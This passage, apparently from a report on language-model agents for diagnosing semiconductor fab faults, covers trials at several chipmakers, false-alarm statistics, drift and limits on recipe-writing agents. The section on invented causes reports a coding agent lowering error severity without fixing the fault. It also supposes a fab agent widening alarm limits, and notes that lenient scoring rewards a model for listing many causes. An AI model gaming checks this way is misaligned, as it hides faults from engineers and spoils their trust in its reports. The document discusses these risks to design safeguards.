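6. **Draft.** The model drafts a work order to refit the part and, as an alternative, a recipe change that would offset its effect. The engineer chooses the repair, since the recipe change would hide the fault and might stop working as the part wears.
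7. **Test.** The technician finds the part 0.3 millimetres too high and refits it. The engineer sends half of a test batch through chamber B and half through a chamber known to be good. The densities are 0.41 and 0.40, a difference small enough to be chance.
8. **Record.** The engineer confirms the cause, returns the chamber to production and adds the case to the archive.

The language model handles steps 3 to 6. Existing software raises the alarm and recognises the pattern, and people do the repair and the test. Speed matters most if the chamber keeps running while engineers look for the cause. At 20 wafers an hour, finding the cause five hours sooner would save 100 wafers, or nearly 16,000 working chips.

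This case is easier than many real ones because the archive contains a similar fault. For a new kind of fault, the model could still find the shared chamber and the recent repair, but it would have to guess how the two were connected. The shared chamber could also mislead the model. If the fab used chamber B mainly for a difficult product, batches from that chamber would have more defects even if it worked properly. The split batch in step 7 guards against this by sending the same product through both chambers.

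### Trials at Samsung and SK hynix

Samsung's own Defect Agent does much of what the example describes. Its image software analyses the size and shape of a defect and the circuit around it. Other parts of the system link the image to the wafer map and the machine's history, then generate and test hypotheses about the cause. According to Herald Business, Samsung developed the agent early in 2026 and is already using it in production while continuing to improve it. Analysis that used to take engineers several hours now takes minutes.

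Samsung has not published how many defects the agent has analysed, how often it was right or whether yield rose. The time saved is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's accuracy, because engineers may lose hours following a wrong diagnosis that took five minutes to produce. Samsung built the agent without outside AI models, so its results are also little evidence of how well Mistral's models would do. A Mistral model would have to improve on the agent Samsung already has, not only on manual work.

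In March 2026, Samsung (2026) also described agents that correct processes, respond to machine alarms and recommend tests when yield changes, but it gave no measured results for the factory.

SK hynix reported at the same Nvidia conference that AI had cut processing time by more than 50 per cent in areas such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026). It did not say what the reduction was measured against. Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Completes Development of In-house Generative AI 'GaiA'... Unveils Three-Year Roadmap* reports that the company had released a test version of a maintenance agent to its staff in 2025. However, the 50 per cent figure may include time saved by other kinds of AI.

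SK hynix is testing how reliable AI agents are in production and expects to finish by the end of 2026. TrendForce reports that the company has tied the performance targets of staff who approve new equipment to the successful introduction of AI software. This gives them an incentive to make the software work, but also to judge it generously.

### Intel's water and cooling systems

Intel's trial has the most detailed figures, although it did not cover the machines that process wafers. Intel used agents on a platform from the software company Seeq to monitor the systems that supply its fabs with very pure water, cooling, gases and chemicals. A fault in any of these systems can contaminate wafers or stop a production line.

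When a reading looks abnormal, Intel's AI agents collect the relevant data, similar past cases and recommended actions, and draft a work order. An engineer gives final approval. *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026) reports that over eight months, Intel detected problems 30 per cent faster and saved about 7.5 million dollars a year in a single case. It also reports 15 to 20 per cent less work for technicians and more than 120,000 hours of labour saved a year.

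A month earlier, the industry association SEMI (2026) had advertised a Seeq webinar on the project. SEMI gave the same figures for detection, workload and hours, but wrote that Intel was "projecting" them. Intel may have achieved them in the meantime, or the article may have presented forecasts as results.

### A Mistral model at Infineon

The German chipmaker Infineon tested an older Mistral model, Mixtral 8x7B, as an assistant for failure analysis, in which a laboratory examines chips to find out why they failed. Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer connected the model to Infineon's database of past cases, its internal wiki and a program that finds air pockets in chip packages (*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, 2025). Burmer works at Infineon.

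The tests put 15 typical questions to many versions of the system, in more than 2,000 runs. The best version used Mixtral and received relevant documents before it began. Its answers averaged 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.25 for the best version of the same kind of agent without the documents. Most versions averaged between 2 and 3. Mixtral also did better than Meta's much larger Llama 3 70B in this type of agent.

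Mixtral graded the answers against reference answers, and it may have favoured those written in its own style. The researchers did not compare the agent with engineers or measure how much time it saved. They found that the quality of the answers depended more on how clear the question was and whether the records contained the answer than on the agent's design. Mistral Large is far newer and would probably give Samsung better answers, but it could not make up for missing records either.

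### Smaller models and suppliers' claims

Hua Hong Grace, a Chinese chipmaker, tested whether a small model running on the company's own computers could explain wafer maps. In *WaferSAGE*, Xu and Lian (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Fine-tuning raised its score from about 4.0 to 6.49 out of 10, compared with 7.15 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The test used public wafer maps. Gemini wrote the reference answers and people checked them, so the test may have favoured Gemini. More importantly, a wafer map doesn't include the machines' history, so nobody could confirm most of the causes, and the score measures how well a model's explanation matches a plausible one.

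Other figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. In SEMICON Korea's *Proactive Yield Maximization in Photolithography via Human-in-the-Loop AI*, the Korean company SemiAI reports that its search system placed relevant causes among its top five suggestions 91 per cent of the time. The company's AI agent was still only a concept. Hitachi (2026) reports that an agent for factories in general found 90 per cent of known causes and remedies, compared with 67 per cent for a language model with ordinary document search. Hitachi had converted the machines' design diagrams into a map of how their parts affect one another. A fab could try the same with its etching machines, if their makers provided the diagrams.

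| Organisation | Task | Compared with | Result | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Defect analysis | Engineers' manual work | Minutes instead of hours | Samsung and industry sources |
| SK hynix | Maintenance and defect analysis | Not stated | More than 50% less time | SK hynix |
| Intel | Water, gas and cooling systems | Earlier monitoring | 30% faster detection | Intel and its supplier, Seeq |
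| Infineon | Questions about failed chips | Other versions of the agent | 3.6 out of 5 | Researchers, one from Infineon |
| Hua Hong Grace | Explaining wafer maps | Gemini 3 Flash | 6.49 against 7.15 out of 10 | The chipmaker's researchers |
| SemiAI | Finding past causes | Not stated | 91% in the top five | Vendor |
| Hitachi | Faults in industrial machines | Language model with search | 90% against 67% | Vendor |

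### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is very accurate. Suppose one wafer in 1,000 is faulty, and a detector catches 99 per cent of faulty wafers but also flags 1 per cent of good ones. Out of 100,000 wafers, it would flag 99 of the 100 faulty ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be correct.

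A fab can make the detector less sensitive. If it flagged only 0.1 per cent of good wafers and caught 95 per cent of faulty ones, about half of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss five of every 100 faulty wafers instead of one. The better setting depends on how much false alarms and missed faults cost. Missing a fault in one wafer costs far less than missing a fault in a machine that damages every wafer after it.

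It usually makes more sense to check each alarm again with a different instrument. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 91 per cent of the wafers that failed both would be faulty. Two programs that examine the same blurred photograph would tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them would not have this benefit.

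When an alarm flags a machine, a language model could help by looking up whether the machine was recently repaired or has a known sensor problem. It should rank the alarms for engineers but not close any, at least until the fab has measured how often the model dismisses real faults.

### Invented causes

A language model can produce a convincing explanation even when the records do not contain one. Fault reports may make this more likely, because most archived reports end with a cause. When Dobrovsky and colleagues included worked examples in their instructions, the models often copied irrelevant details from them, such as the reference numbers of other cases. Removing the examples improved the answers.

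Training can make the problem worse if the scoring is too lenient. Xu and Lian's automatic score rewarded expected terms and deducted points for false ones. They then adjusted it to agree more closely with an AI judge, which cut the weight of the penalty from 40 to 10 per cent. With such a small penalty, a model may score well by listing many causes, even if only one is right.

Samsung could require the model to link every fact in a diagnosis to a log entry or report, and have an ordinary program check that the entry exists and contains the quoted number. This would catch invented records but not false conclusions drawn from real ones. To test the conclusion, the model should propose a measurement that could prove its explanation wrong, as in step 5 of the example. Only causes that an engineer has confirmed should enter the archive, or the model will later use its own mistakes as evidence.

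An agent may also suppress a warning instead of fixing its cause. TechSpot reported that when Samsung's System LSI Business used Claude Code for chip design, the tool sometimes lowered the severity of error messages without fixing the underlying problem. An agent in a fab could do the same by widening the limits on a control chart until the alarm stopped. An agent that diagnoses faults should therefore not have permission to change alarm limits.

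### Changes in the process

A model trained on past data gradually fits a fab's process less well as engineers adjust recipes, parts wear out, and new products bring new kinds of defects. This is called drift. TSMC is using Nvidia's tools for image inspection partly to reduce how often it has to relabel images or retrain its models when conditions change, according to Industry Asia Pacific.

Drift can be hard to notice because faults are rare. Suppose the detector above stopped working and flagged nothing. An engineer who inspected 1,000 unflagged wafers would find one faulty wafer on average, and more than a third of the time would find none. Regularly testing the detector on images of known defects would expose such a failure within minutes. But this doesn't test whether the detector recognises new kinds of defects, so the fab also has to compare the detector's predictions with the results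 of the final electrical tests, which arrive weeks later.

The documents that a language model searches go out of date too. Each one needs a label with its date and the process version it applies to, so the search software can leave out outdated ones. After a major change to a machine, the fab can go back to manual diagnosis until the model passes a test on new cases.

### The cost of a wrong recipe

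A bad recipe can do more harm than a bad diagnosis, because it can ruin wafers rather than just waste an engineer's time. Suppose a machine processes 20 wafers an hour and a faulty recipe causes damage that only the electrical tests reveal, two weeks later. By then, the machine has processed 6,720 wafers, which at $10,000 each cost about $67 million to process. Testing the recipe on one batch of 25 wafers and waiting for the results would have risked $250,000.

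Waiting two weeks for every change would be too slow, so fabs can try a change in a simulation, then on bare test wafers, then on part of a batch, and keep the old recipe ready in case the change fails. Researchers also use simulations to test the AI itself. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) uses a simulated machine to study how well language models tune the deposition of very thin films.

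A laboratory experiment from September 2026 shows how to restrict an agent that writes recipes for a real machine. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), people set the target, materials, pressure and gas flows. The agent chose the order and duration of the layers and some valve settings. Its login let it submit recipes but not send direct commands to the machine. A human operator could refuse any request, and the agent had to accept the refusal as final. The operator also ran one recipe first without the piece to be coated.

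A fab would need stricter limits, because it has more machines and each wafer has already gone through many expensive steps. Software outside the model should enforce those limits. If a recipe allows a pressure between 20 and 30 units, the machine should reject a setting of 300, even if the model outputs it and an engineer approves it by mistake.

Most of these projects rely on human approval as a safeguard, but it gets weaker with routine. Suppose an engineer receives 60 drafts a day and three are wrong. After weeks of approving nearly everything, the engineer may stop reading closely and miss those three. The fab could let software approve small changes within a tested range, so that engineers have fewer drafts to read, and require two signatures on large changes. It could also add a few drafts with deliberate mistakes, blocked from reaching any machine, and count how many the engineers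 catch.
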